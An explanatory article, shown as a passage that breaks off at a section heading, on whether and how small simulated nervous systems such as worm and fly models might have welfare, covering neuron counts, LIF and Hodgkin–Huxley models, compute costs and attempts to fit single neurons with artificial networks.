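# How small and how simple a simulated nervous system could be and still have welfare

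## What is a simulated nervous system, and what would it mean for one to have welfare?

A simulated nervous system is a computer model whose parts represent the neurons and connections of an animal, real or invented. Neuroscientists build such models mainly to find out how brains produce behaviour, and they have got furthest with two very small animals, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Both have a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. The survey *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes worm models that reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body, and fly models that cover the whole brain and reproduce the known activity of some of its circuits.

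Biologists disagree about whether a living fly can suffer, and many are more doubtful about the worm. If the fly can suffer, could a running model of its nervous system suffer too, and how much of the fly would the model have to contain? The answer depends partly on how many neurons the model must include and in how much detail it must reproduce what each one does. It also depends on what experience is, a question that computing cannot settle.

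### Neurons and the signals between them

A neuron is a cell specialised for electrical signalling. It maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and input from other cells raises or lowers that voltage. In many neurons, input that raises the voltage past a threshold triggers a spike, an all-or-none pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon. Spikes from a given cell are much alike, but their timing and frequency vary.

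The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other cells. At a chemical synapse, the arriving spike makes the sending cell release a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and slightly raises (excitation) or lowers (inhibition) the receiving cell's voltage. Gap junctions also connect some neurons directly, letting current flow from one to the other. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimates that the average human neuron has around 7,000 synaptic connections. The entire worm has only about 5,000 chemical synapses, along with some 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, according to the wiring diagram that John White and colleagues published in 1986.

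The worm is also unusual in that only a few of its neurons seem to spike. Its motor neurons appear to rely on graded potentials, which are voltages that vary continuously.

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and the neuropeptides, that change the way many neurons respond over seconds or longer. They can act on cells that share no synapse with the cell that released them, so the same wiring can behave differently in a hungry animal and a fed one. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and biologists have so far matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. A wiring diagram shows none of this. When Randi and colleagues (2023) activated worm neurons with light and recorded how the others responded, signals often took routes that one would not have predicted from the wiring alone.

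### What a simulation keeps

A simulation reduces all this to units, connections and a rule for updating them. Each unit holds one or more numbers, typically a voltage or a firing rate. Each connection has a weight, positive if the sending neuron excites its target and negative if it inhibits it. At every time step the computer works out each unit's next value from the present ones:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + Δ*t*) = *f*( *x*ᵢ(*t*), Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*), *I*ᵢ(*t*) )

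Here *x*ᵢ is the state of unit *i*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, *I*ᵢ is any input from outside the network, and *f* is the update rule. The rule may be very simple, as in leaky integrate-and-fire models, which track one voltage per neuron, or it may represent the cell's ion channels and branching shape.

In a toy model with three units, a "touch" unit excites a "retreat" unit with weight 0.8, and a "food" unit inhibits it with weight −0.5. The model backs away whenever the retreat unit's total input reaches 0.5. A touch of strength 1 gives 0.8, so the model retreats. The same touch with food present gives 0.3, so it stays. A touch of strength 1.5 gives 0.7 even with food present, so it retreats.

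The weights are hard to determine for a real animal. Modellers often use the number of synapses between two neurons as the weight. *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* does this for the worm, and leaves out the size of each synapse because nobody yet knows how size affects transmission. Electron microscopy, the source of nearly all connectomes, also records little about receptors, ion channels or which transmitter a cell uses, so modellers have to infer these or tune them until the model matches recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions and found that none did well on all ten. Most leave out neuromodulation.

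An emulation is a simulation faithful enough to reproduce the animal's own neural activity and behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues add that it must produce the right outputs through the same internal dynamics as the original, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a failure is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely make one up, because the diary doesn't contain enough information to determine what the writer's brain was like. Similarly, a simulated worm could crawl correctly without sharing the real worm's internal dynamics.

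A connectome stored on a disk does nothing, so if anything here could have welfare, it is the running process, in which the units change one another's states over time.

### Sentience, valence and welfare

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, in particular ones that feel good or bad. Weir, in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* (2026), divides it into consciousness and valence. A creature is conscious, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's sense, if there is something it is like to be that creature. Valence is how good or bad an experience is for the one who has it. Toothache and nausea have negative valence, quenching a thirst has positive valence, and looking at a brick wall may have none. Consciousness could in principle exist without valence. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that some ancient animals, perhaps like jellyfish, had only a meaningless background buzz of sensation.

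Writers use these terms differently. The charity Animal Ethics, in its review of the neuroscience of invertebrates, treats "sentience" and "consciousness" as synonyms. "Valence" is easier to misread, because neuroscientists also use it for the value that a nervous system assigns to a stimulus, with no claim about feeling. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) describes neurons that represent learned valences in the fly larva, meaning that the activity of those cells reflects whether a smell has come to predict something good or bad. A programmer can give a simulation valence in this sense by writing code that assigns values to stimuli.

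Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, the satisfaction of desires, or goods such as knowledge and friendship. A desire theorist might say that a system with goals but no feelings does badly when its goals go unmet. But nearly all the argument about worms and flies is about feeling, so welfare here means mainly the balance of good and bad experiences. An animal or a model without sentience has no welfare in this sense, so damage to it is not bad for it, just as damage to a car is not bad for the car.

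A separate dispute is whether a computer could have experiences of any kind. Rethink Priorities finds it conceivable that a program with no neurons is conscious, and equally conceivable that billions of neurons swirling in a laboratory jar are not. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of, can accept both claims, but people who tie experience to living tissue reject the first.

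### Processing that might matter to welfare

If a small nervous system has good and bad experiences, some of its activity presumably has to do with good and bad. The most basic candidate is activity that registers harm or benefit. Nociception, the detection and processing of damaging stimuli, is widespread among animals, and even *C. elegans* has specialised cells for it. But nociception is not the same as pain. Rethink Priorities points out that people paralysed from the neck down can still show spinal reflexes that they do not feel. A reflex can also be very simple, since the knee-jerk needs only two neurons.

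Valuing goes further by placing stimuli on a scale from worth approaching to worth avoiding. In the fly larva, one brain region handles innate values and another, the mushroom body, handles learned ones. Winding and colleagues traced the neurons on which the two converge, and at least one of these can push the animal either towards a stimulus or away from it. After reward or punishment, the mushroom body receives teaching signals, mostly from dopamine neurons, that adjust the value it gives a smell. Rethink Priorities considers help with learning a likely reason that feelings evolved, because conscious pain tends to leave a lasting memory, and with it lasting changes in behaviour, while nociception usually does not.

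Researchers have given trade-offs the most weight as evidence. The physiologist Michel Cabanac found that people put up with cold or muscular pain for longer when he paid them more, and he proposed that pleasure and pain serve as a common currency in which an animal can compare unlike things, such as a meal and an injury. According to Weir, this idea came into doubt once biologists found similar trade-offs in crabs, bees and finally the worm.

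The toy model registers touch and food, puts them on one scale, the running total, and trades one off against the other. One more line of code would make it learn, by raising the touch weight by 0.1 after every contact that does damage. After three such contacts the weight is 1.1, so a touch of strength 1 with food present totals 0.6, and the model retreats where before it stayed. It then has all four kinds of processing in three units and a few lines of code, yet hardly anyone would say that it is in pain. Either these kinds of processing are not enough in so bare a form, and something about their scale, organisation or physical basis makes the difference, or experience is far more common than almost anyone supposes.

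Behaviour does not settle whether a system has experiences, since either can occur without the other. Sleepwalkers unlock doors and make snacks without awareness. Kate Bainbridge, a patient whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative, later reported that she had been awake and frightened through much of her treatment. Evolutionary kinship helps with rats, whose brains resemble human ones, but it helps much less with flies and even less with software. If programmers tuned a simulation until it drew back from simulated heat, that response is mainly evidence of the tuning.

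### How many neurons animals have

Neuron counts range from zero in sponges to an estimated 257 billion in elephants. The tiny parasite *Intoshia variabili* has four to six. The figures for the animals discussed most often vary widely in quality.

The count of 302 neurons in the worm comes from White's group. *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* divides them into 20 in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, and 282 in the rest of the body. The count is for hermaphrodites; males have around 80 more. Some recent papers give 300 without explaining the difference.

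Researchers have now counted the fly's neurons directly. Winding and colleagues reconstructed 3,016 neurons in the larva, of which 480 bring input into the brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) counts 139,255 neurons in the adult brain, well above the round 100,000 in older literature. The ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart to the spinal cord, adds about 20,000 more, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports 166,691 in a male fly's brain and cord together, including the sensory fibres that run in from the body.

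The honeybee and mouse figures are weaker, and are good enough only as order-of-magnitude estimates. According to Animal Ethics, the philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron assumed the usual figure of a million neurons for the bee in an argument about insect consciousness, and did not count them themselves. Weir gives about 70 million for the mouse brain without citing a count, while Zanichelli and colleagues equate a million mouse neurons with roughly 1% of the brain, which implies a total nearer 100 million.

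Even the well-known estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all male. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five women's brains and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference.

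| Animal | Neurons | What the figure covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, hermaphrodite | 302 | Whole nervous system | White's reconstruction, as broken down in *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* |
| Fruit fly, larva | 3,016 | Brain and its input neurons | Direct count, Winding and colleagues |
| Fruit fly, adult female | 139,255 | Brain only | Direct count, Dorkenwald and colleagues |
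| Fruit fly, adult female | about 160,000 | Brain and nerve cord | Expected total, Bates and colleagues |
| Fruit fly, adult male | 166,691 | Brain and nerve cord | Direct count, Berg and colleagues |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | Brain only | Second-hand, Animal Ethics |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Brain only | Second-hand, Weir |
| Human | about 86 billion (61–99 billion) | Brain only | Estimate from nine brains in two studies, reanalysed by Goriely |

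### Three numbers that get mixed up

Discussions of small minds easily confuse three different numbers. The first is the number of neurons in an animal, which is a fact about the animal. The second is the number of units in a simulation, which its builder chooses. The third is the minimum number of neurons that sentience requires, if there is one, and any claim about that minimum depends on a theory of consciousness.

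A table in *Edge-colored directed subgraph enumeration on the connectome* lists 473 "neurons" for the adult hermaphrodite *C. elegans*, which has 302. According to the caption, two of the adult worm datasets also include muscles and other end-organs. Other network models of the same animal have 279 or 280 units because their builders left out the pharynx. If a theory of consciousness set its threshold at 400 neurons, someone using the figure of 473 would wrongly conclude that the worm met it.

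Counts of the fly's neurons also vary. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* analyses 127,978 neurons, while Dorkenwald and colleagues counted 139,255 in a later release of the same brain. Most of the cells missing from the earlier release were light receptors in the eyes. A detailed model may also split each neuron into several compartments, so that it has more parts than neurons. In a network trained only to predict recorded activity, a unit need not correspond to any cell.

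The theoretical minimum is the hardest of the three to determine. On Klein and Barron's view, which Animal Ethics sets out, the number of neurons matters only through the organisation it makes possible. Nobody knows which organisation consciousness needs, so nobody can yet say how few neurons would be enough. The same review mentions a model network of 12 neurons that can sort simple visual patterns, and others of a few hundred units that handle basic numerical tasks. These counts apply to particular tasks and don't establish a minimum for sentience. The larger networks are about the size of a worm's nervous system only by coincidence.

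## How do simple and detailed neuron models work, and what does each leave out?

Simulated neurons usually follow one of two kinds of update rule. Leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) models add spikes by a preset rule. Models based on the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the squid's giant axon calculate each spike from the ion movements that cause it. Modellers can extend either kind, so a "simple" model sometimes includes things that a "detailed" one lacks.

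### The leaky integrate-and-fire model

A neuron's membrane stores electric charge and lets some of it leak away. The LIF model keeps these two properties and drops nearly everything else:

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*ᵣₑₛₜ) + *R* *I*

*V* is the voltage across the membrane, and *V*ᵣₑₛₜ is the value it returns to when the cell receives no input. *R* is the membrane's resistance, *I* is the input current, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly the voltage leaks back toward rest. The equation doesn't produce spikes by itself, so when *V* reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets *V* to a value usually at or near rest.

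Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds (ms), *R* is 100 megaohms, the threshold is 15 millivolts (mV) above rest, and the voltage resets to rest after each spike. Under a constant current, the voltage climbs towards a ceiling of *R* × *I* above rest. A current of 0.1 nanoamps (nA) gives a ceiling of 10 mV, so the neuron never fires. A current of 0.2 nA gives a ceiling of 20 mV, and the voltage reaches the threshold after 20 × ln(20/5), or about 28 ms. It then resets and climbs again, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. Doubling the current to 0.4 nA shortens the climb to 9.4 ms and raises the rate to about 106 spikes a second.

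In a network, the current comes from other neurons. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) built a worm network of 302 LIF units this way. Each unit's entire state is two numbers, a current and a voltage. Each arriving spike adds the weight of its connection to the current, which fades with time. The current pushes the voltage up or down, and the unit fires if the voltage has reached the threshold.

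Those two numbers contain little information about past input. If an input raises the example neuron's voltage by 10 mV and then stops, only 0.5 mV of that increase is left after 60 ms. Any longer-lasting effect has to come from loops in the network or from variables that the modeller adds.

*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compares eleven neuron models against 20 features of real spiking neurons. It reports that the LIF model fires steadily under steady input, fires faster when the input is stronger, and responds best to inputs that arrive close together. The model cannot fire in bursts, produce the rebound spike that many real neurons fire when inhibition ends, or switch between a resting state and a firing state after a brief pulse. Its threshold is also fixed, whereas a real neuron may not fire in response to a 10 mV push but then fire in response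 to an identical one if a brief inhibitory input came in between.

Izhikevich concluded that the LIF neuron was "one of the worst models to use in simulations", except for proving mathematical results. He was also recommending his own two-variable model, which can reproduce all 20 features (though not all at once, since some exclude each other). Jolivet (2004) is more favourable to simple models, citing work in which generalised integrate-and-fire models approximated Hodgkin and Huxley's squid axon with high accuracy. But generalised models add terms that the plain LIF equation lacks, and a squid's axon is much simpler to imitate than a whole cortical neuron.

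### What Hodgkin and Huxley added

Ions cross the membrane through channels, and many channels open or close as the voltage changes. The Hodgkin–Huxley equation adds up the currents that result:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*ₙₐ) − *g*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *E*ₖ) − *g*ₗ(*V* − *E*ₗ)

On the left, *C* is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge. On the right, *I* is again the input current. The next term is the sodium current, where *g*ₙₐ is the conductance with every sodium channel open, *m*³*h* is the fraction open now, and *E*ₙₐ is the voltage at which there would be no net flow of sodium ions. The potassium term works the same way, with *n*⁴ as the open fraction. The last term is the leak current, which has a constant conductance and is the only one of these three membrane currents that the LIF model keeps.

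The letters *m*, *h* and *n* stand for gates. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured a sodium channel as having three gates of one kind and one of another, all of which must be open for current to pass, hence the powers. Each gate variable runs from 0 to 1 and has its own equation, for example:

d*m*/d*t* = α(*V*)(1 − *m*) − β(*V*)*m*

Here α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close, and both depend on the voltage.

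The model can now produce a spike without a threshold rule. When the squid axon is at rest, *m* is about 0.05 and *h* about 0.6, so the open fraction of sodium channels, *m*³*h*, is less than 0.01% and hardly any sodium gets in. An input that raises the voltage opens *m* gates, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more gates. If *m* reaches 0.9 before *h* changes, the open fraction is 44%, nearly 6,000 times the resting value. The *h* gates then close, the slower potassium gates open, and potassium flowing out brings the voltage back down. The axon is harder to excite for a short time afterwards, because the gates have not yet returned to their resting state.

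The gates also make the extra behaviour possible. Inhibition resets some of them, so a cell can be more excitable just after inhibition than if it had never been inhibited. A slow inward current can drive a burst of spikes, or hold the voltage at a plateau after the input has ended. Izhikevich discusses several proposals for what bursts do in a brain. They may get a signal across synapses that often fail to transmit a single spike, affect the receiving cell more strongly, or reach only those cells that respond to the burst's internal rhythm. But Izhikevich found the behaviour of the squid equations "quite limited" with the original parameter values. Modellers have to retune the parameters to get the full range, and they usually add other types of channel too.

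The equation needs different ions for the worm *C. elegans*, which has no voltage-gated sodium channels. Calcium excites its neurons, as sodium does in mammals (Hasani, Beneder and colleagues, 2017). The neuron model in *SIM-CE*, their paper, therefore has a calcium current, a potassium current, a second potassium current that depends on the calcium inside the cell, and a leak current. It also tracks calcium as it enters the cell, binds to proteins, and leaves through a pump.

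Their synapse does not wait for a spike. The fraction of its maximum conductance that is open depends smoothly on the voltage of the sending cell:

fraction open = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*V*ₚᵣₑ − *V*₀)/*k*))

*V*ₚᵣₑ is the sender's voltage, *V*₀ is the voltage at which the synapse is half open, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. With *V*₀ at −25 mV and *k* at 5 mV, both within the ranges that Hasani and colleagues give, a rise in the sender from −30 to −20 mV takes the synapse from 27% to 73% open. The 10 mV rise in the LIF example doesn't affect any other cell because it stops short of the threshold. This is a serious omission in a model of an animal in which most neurons seem to rely on graded potentials.

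A modeller can easily add graded signalling to the LIF model, however, by deleting the threshold and reset from its equation and attaching the smooth synapse. The resulting neuron has one voltage and no ion channels. Biophysically detailed models often include graded signalling, but a model doesn't need ion channels to have it.

### Cells with branches

The equations so far treat a neuron as a single point with the same voltage everywhere. Real neurons have dendrites, branching extensions that receive most of a vertebrate neuron's input, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ a great deal from the voltage at the cell body. A multi-compartment model cuts the cell into short pieces, gives each its own voltage, and lets current flow between neighbours:

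*C*ⱼ d*V*ⱼ/d*t* = *I*ⱼ − (ion currents in piece *j*) + Σₖ *g*ⱼₖ(*V*ₖ − *V*ⱼ)

According to the last term, piece *j* gains charge from any neighbour *k* at a higher voltage and loses it to any neighbour at a lower one, in proportion to *g*ⱼₖ, the conductance of the join. A model with shorter pieces approximates the real cell more closely but takes longer to compute. In the simulation program NEURON, the user describes a cell as a set of unbranched sections and chooses at how many points along each section the program calculates the voltage.

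When a model divides the cell into compartments, an input's effect depends on where it arrives. Suppose a synapse pulls a patch of membrane towards a voltage 60 mV above rest, and its conductance is a quarter of the patch's leak conductance. Alone, it settles the patch at 12 mV above rest. Two such synapses on the same patch produce 20 mV rather than 24, because the higher voltage reduces the force driving current through each synapse. On distant branches, they interfere with each other much less, so their combined effect at the cell body is closer to the sum of their separate effects. An LIF unit with fixed weights would add the two inputs to get 24 mV wherever the synapses were.

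If the dendrites have voltage-gated channels of their own, two nearby inputs may instead strengthen each other. Together they may open channels that neither could open alone, and set off a voltage spike or plateau confined to one branch. The cell then computes something more complex than a weighted sum of its inputs, and a modeller may need many simple units to reproduce one neuron.

Not every multi-compartment model can produce local dendritic spikes. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, publishes models of individual brain cells in two versions. The models in its *Perisomatic Single Neurons* use the cell's real branching shape but put the ion channels at the cell body. The "all active" models described in its *Biophysical Modeling* (2016) also have Hodgkin–Huxley-type channels in the dendrites, because these strongly affect how a cortical neuron turns input into output.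 Both versions would count as biophysically detailed, but only the "all active" models can produce these spikes.

The table gives what each kind of model includes before anyone extends it.

| Feature | LIF | Hodgkin–Huxley type, one compartment | Multi-compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | One per neuron | One per neuron | One per piece |
| Spikes | Added by a rule | Arise from ion channels | Arise from ion channels and can travel along the cell |
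| Bursts, rebound, plateaus | No | With suitable channels | With suitable channels |
| Branching shape and position of synapses | No | No | Yes |
| Local spikes in dendrites | No | No | Only if the dendrites have active channels |
| Graded output | No | Only with a graded synapse | Only with a graded synapse |
| Neuromodulators | No | No | No |
| Learning | No | No | No |
| Glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones | No | No | No |

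### Detail is not one scale

Each of the bottom three rows has the same entry in every column. Neuromodulation and learning are separate from how detailed the neuron model is, so a modeller can add them to any model from LIF to multi-compartment.

One extra variable can crudely imitate the effect of dopamine or a neuropeptide on the LIF neuron that stayed silent at 0.1 nA. The neuron's input is multiplied by (1 + *M*), where *M* represents the local level of a neuromodulator and drifts back to zero over several seconds. While *M* is 1, the voltage ceiling is 20 mV instead of 10 and the neuron fires every 28 ms, with the same wiring and the same input. In more careful work in 2009, Mark Humphries and colleagues fitted reduced models to the effects of dopamine on neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the mammalian brain. Their paper is in the reference list of *Artificial neuron model (Izhikevich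 2003, 2004, 2007)*, an entry in ModelDB, a public archive of neuron models.

Modellers often add learning through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection typically grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires just after. Izhikevich reports that 100,000 of his two-variable neurons, connected with realistic delays and this learning rule, organised themselves into groups that fired in patterns precise to the millisecond. The programmer can make learning depend on reward by multiplying each change in connection strength by a dopamine-like signal. Intel's Loihi 2 chip, on which Rosen and colleagues ran their worm network, supports both the plain and the reward-dependent rule in hardware.

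A neuron model can be detailed in some respects and simple in others. One with many ion channels may reproduce the shape of every spike to within a millivolt and still have synaptic weights that never change and no equivalent of hunger or arousal.

### What the arithmetic costs

Izhikevich also counted the operations each model needs to simulate one millisecond. An LIF neuron with a time step of 1 ms takes about five (four additions or multiplications and one comparison), and his own model takes 13. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes 1,200, or 240 times as many as the LIF neuron, because each step takes 120 operations and the steps must be only 0.1 ms long to capture the shape of each spike.

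Multiplying the operations per neuron by the worm's 302 neurons, or by the roughly 139,000 in the adult fly brain, gives the operations needed to simulate one second of the animal's neural activity, excluding synapses. The last column is only a rough guide. It assumes that each neuron has 300 compartments and that each compartment requires as many operations as a full Hodgkin–Huxley cell.

| | LIF | Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | Hodgkin–Huxley, 300 compartments |
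|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 302 neurons | 1.5 million | 362 million | 109 billion |
| Fly brain, 139,000 neurons | 695 million | 167 billion | 50 trillion |

This comparison depends on Izhikevich's assumptions. He counted each exponential function as ten operations and gave the LIF neuron a time step ten times as long as the Hodgkin–Huxley model's. Rosen and colleagues ran their LIF neurons with steps of 0.02 ms. At that step size, an LIF neuron needs about 250 operations per millisecond, and the gap to Hodgkin–Huxley shrinks from 240-fold to about fivefold. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) re-examined three claims from Izhikevich's paper that they describe as widely accepted, including the claim that the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes too much computation to use at scale.

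Leaving out synapses makes the simple model in particular seem to need less computation than it does. Rosen and colleagues cite a simulation of the fly brain with about 50 million synapses, or roughly 360 per neuron. If every neuron fired ten times a second and each spike required one addition per synapse, the synapses would require 500 million additions a second. Including them would nearly double the LIF figure for the fly but barely change the Hodgkin–Huxley one.

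The number of operations is also a poor guide to how long a program will run. Rosen and colleagues simulated 300 ms of worm time, which by Izhikevich's count takes about 23 million operations, a trivial load for a modern processor. Yet the run took 31 seconds with NEURON on a low-power Nvidia computer and 0.026 seconds on Loihi 2, which keeps each neuron's state next to the circuits that update it. Both machines ran integrate-and-fire neurons, so the 1,200-fold difference comes from the hardware and software, not a simpler model. Memory use also grew faster than the number of neurons. Going from 18 active neurons to all 302, a 17-fold increase, took 121 times as much memory, and Rosen and colleagues attribute the excess to the connections.

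The voltages also differed between Loihi 2 and NEURON, with a correlation of only 0.43 across the full network, although the spike trains were fairly close. That might be tolerable in a simulation of a brain whose neurons spike, but in a worm, small voltage changes may be most of the signal.

### What large machines have changed

In 2004 Izhikevich thought that a modeller could run only tens of coupled Hodgkin–Huxley neurons in real time. The largest detailed simulation since then is a model of the whole mouse cortex, which Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and presented in November 2025. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 connected regions, according to the lead authors' university (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron consists of hundreds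 of compartments, and that simulating one second of activity takes at most 32 seconds. He said slowdowns of several thousand times are not unusual for such detailed models, even much smaller ones.

Arkhipov also noted that the model has no plasticity, neuromodulators or detailed sensory input, and that running a brain model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete ...". Neulite's *Publication*, a page from the developers of the simulation software, says that the neurons are perisomatic. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* explains that perisomatic models place the major ion channels around the cell body and replace the real axon with a simplified one. So although the model has hundreds of compartments per cell, it should show little of the local spiking that active dendrites make possible.

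The Fugaku simulation needed far more computation per neuron than Izhikevich's estimate. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulation's speed as an estimated 7.31 quadrillion operations per second on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. If that speed and the 32-fold slowdown come from the same run, each neuron took about 26 million operations per simulated millisecond, some 22,000 times Izhikevich's figure for a one-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley cell. The compartments account for a factor of several hundred. The rest presumably comes from finer time steps, extra types of channel, and nearly 2,900 synapses per neuron.

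At that rate, one node handles about 62 neurons. A worm modelled in the same style would need five nodes and a fly brain about 2,250, a small part of the machine. This assumes that the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and that each worm or fly neuron takes as much computation as a mouse neuron. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because worm and fly neurons have fewer synapses.

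Feng and colleagues prioritized size over biological detail. They simulated 86 billion LIF neurons, as many as in a human brain, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each neuron had much less biological detail than those in the mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku. The model had 100 trillion synapses, or about 1,200 per neuron, compared with the roughly 7,000 that Rethink Priorities gives for a human brain. The wiring came from brain scans, which show how strongly small blocks of tissue connect but not which cell connects to which. The program drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random and kept them fixed. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

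Both runs used less than 2% of their computer's theoretical peak speed. This agrees with the view of Zanichelli and colleagues that memory and the links between processors now limit mammal-sized simulations more than raw speed does. Insect-sized simulations mostly no longer face this limit. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system, and programs such as the one described in *SimHH* (Engelen, 2025) spread Hodgkin–Huxley networks over several graphics processors.

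For the worm and the fly, then, computing power is no longer a good reason to choose the simple model. The obstacle to using a detailed one is a lack of measurements. Hasani and colleagues' worm neuron has about twenty adjustable parameters, and their ranges for the calcium pump, the synapses and the gap junctions each span a factor of ten. The Allen Institute narrows such ranges for mouse cells by recording how a neuron responds to injected steps of current. It then uses a search algorithm to adjust the model's channel densities until the model responds the same way, and tests the result on other stimuli. Doing this for a fly would mean getting an electrode into each of some 139,000 cells, or finding out how far cells of the same type can share parameters.

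## How many simple units does it take to stand in for one biological neuron?

A modeller who can't measure a neuron's ion channels may still be able to copy its behaviour by training a network of simple units to give the same output for the same input. The size of the smallest network that succeeds is a rough measure of how much computing the neuron does. The usual figure for one large cell in a rat's cortex is about 1,000 units. Later work has cut this to about a tenth, on one way of counting. Nobody appears to have published a figure for any worm or fly neuron.

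### Fitting a network to a detailed cell

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, started from a multi-compartment model of a pyramidal cell in the hippocampus. Pyramidal cells are the main type of neuron in the mammalian forebrain and have large, branching dendrites. The team activated dozens of synapses at a time and found that a short formula predicted how fast the cell fired:

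firing rate ≈ *g*( Σᵢ αᵢ *s*(*n*ᵢ) )

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of active synapses on branch *i*, *s* is an S-shaped curve, αᵢ is the branch's influence on the cell body, and *g* turns the total into a firing rate. Each of the cell's several dozen thin end branches acts as one unit, and the cell body acts as another that adds up their outputs. If the curve is *s*(*n*) = 1/(1 + e^(5−*n*)), ten active synapses on one branch contribute 0.99, while one on each of ten branches contributes a total of 0.18. An LIF unit with equal weights would respond identically in both cases. Later recordings from rat cortical neurons supported this model, showing that nearby inputs on the same thin branch combined along an S-shaped curve and inputs to different branches added.

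A neuron's firing rate is fairly easy to predict because it doesn't include the timing of each spike. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to predict every spike to the millisecond. They fed random input spikes across the dendritic tree of an existing model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from rat cortex, with 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

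The team scored spike prediction by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. As a check, the team first fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit (one between the input and the output) scored 0.997. The rat cell was much harder to fit, and only a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to each successive stretch of input, did it well. That network scored 0.991 and had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in all. For the version published in *Neuron* a year later, Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) gives five to eight layers and about 1,000 units in most of the networks. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from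 the Hebrew University's brain research centre, puts the total at 600 to 900.

Most of the difficulty of imitating the neuron comes from its NMDA receptors. These receptors pass more current when the voltage around them is already high, so the effect of one synapse depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the model neuron, a single layer of 128 units fitted it as well as seven layers had before. They also fitted one dendritic branch of a mouse neuron, with nine synapses and its NMDA receptors intact, using four units.

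### Why 1,000 is not a constant of nature

Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound because their training might have failed to find a smaller one. Michael London told Quanta Magazine that the team had tried many designs and "mostly failed". He also said that needing 1,000 artificial neurons doesn't make the cell 1,000 times as complex as a single artificial neuron.

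The units are also more powerful than LIF neurons. The single unit that reproduced the integrate-and-fire neuron received the last 80 ms of input from 100 synapses, with a separate weight for each synapse at each millisecond. It therefore had 8,000 weights, while the neuron it reproduced had 100. The units in the larger networks use stretches of past activity in the same way. Replacing them might take many more than 896 LIF neurons, or fewer if someone found a better arrangement.

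A network with an AUC of 0.991 can still produce many false spikes. A cell that fires once a second is silent for the other 999 milliseconds, so a network with a false alarm in 0.2% of them adds about two false spikes a second. Some of these will fall close to a real spike and do little harm. But in a model of a whole brain, each false spike becomes input to other neurons, and tests on single cells don't measure how such errors build up.

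The number could also be higher, because a real neuron may do things that the detailed model leaves out. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta that the experiment compares one model with another. Nobody can yet record everything that goes into and comes out of a real neuron.

### Getting the number down

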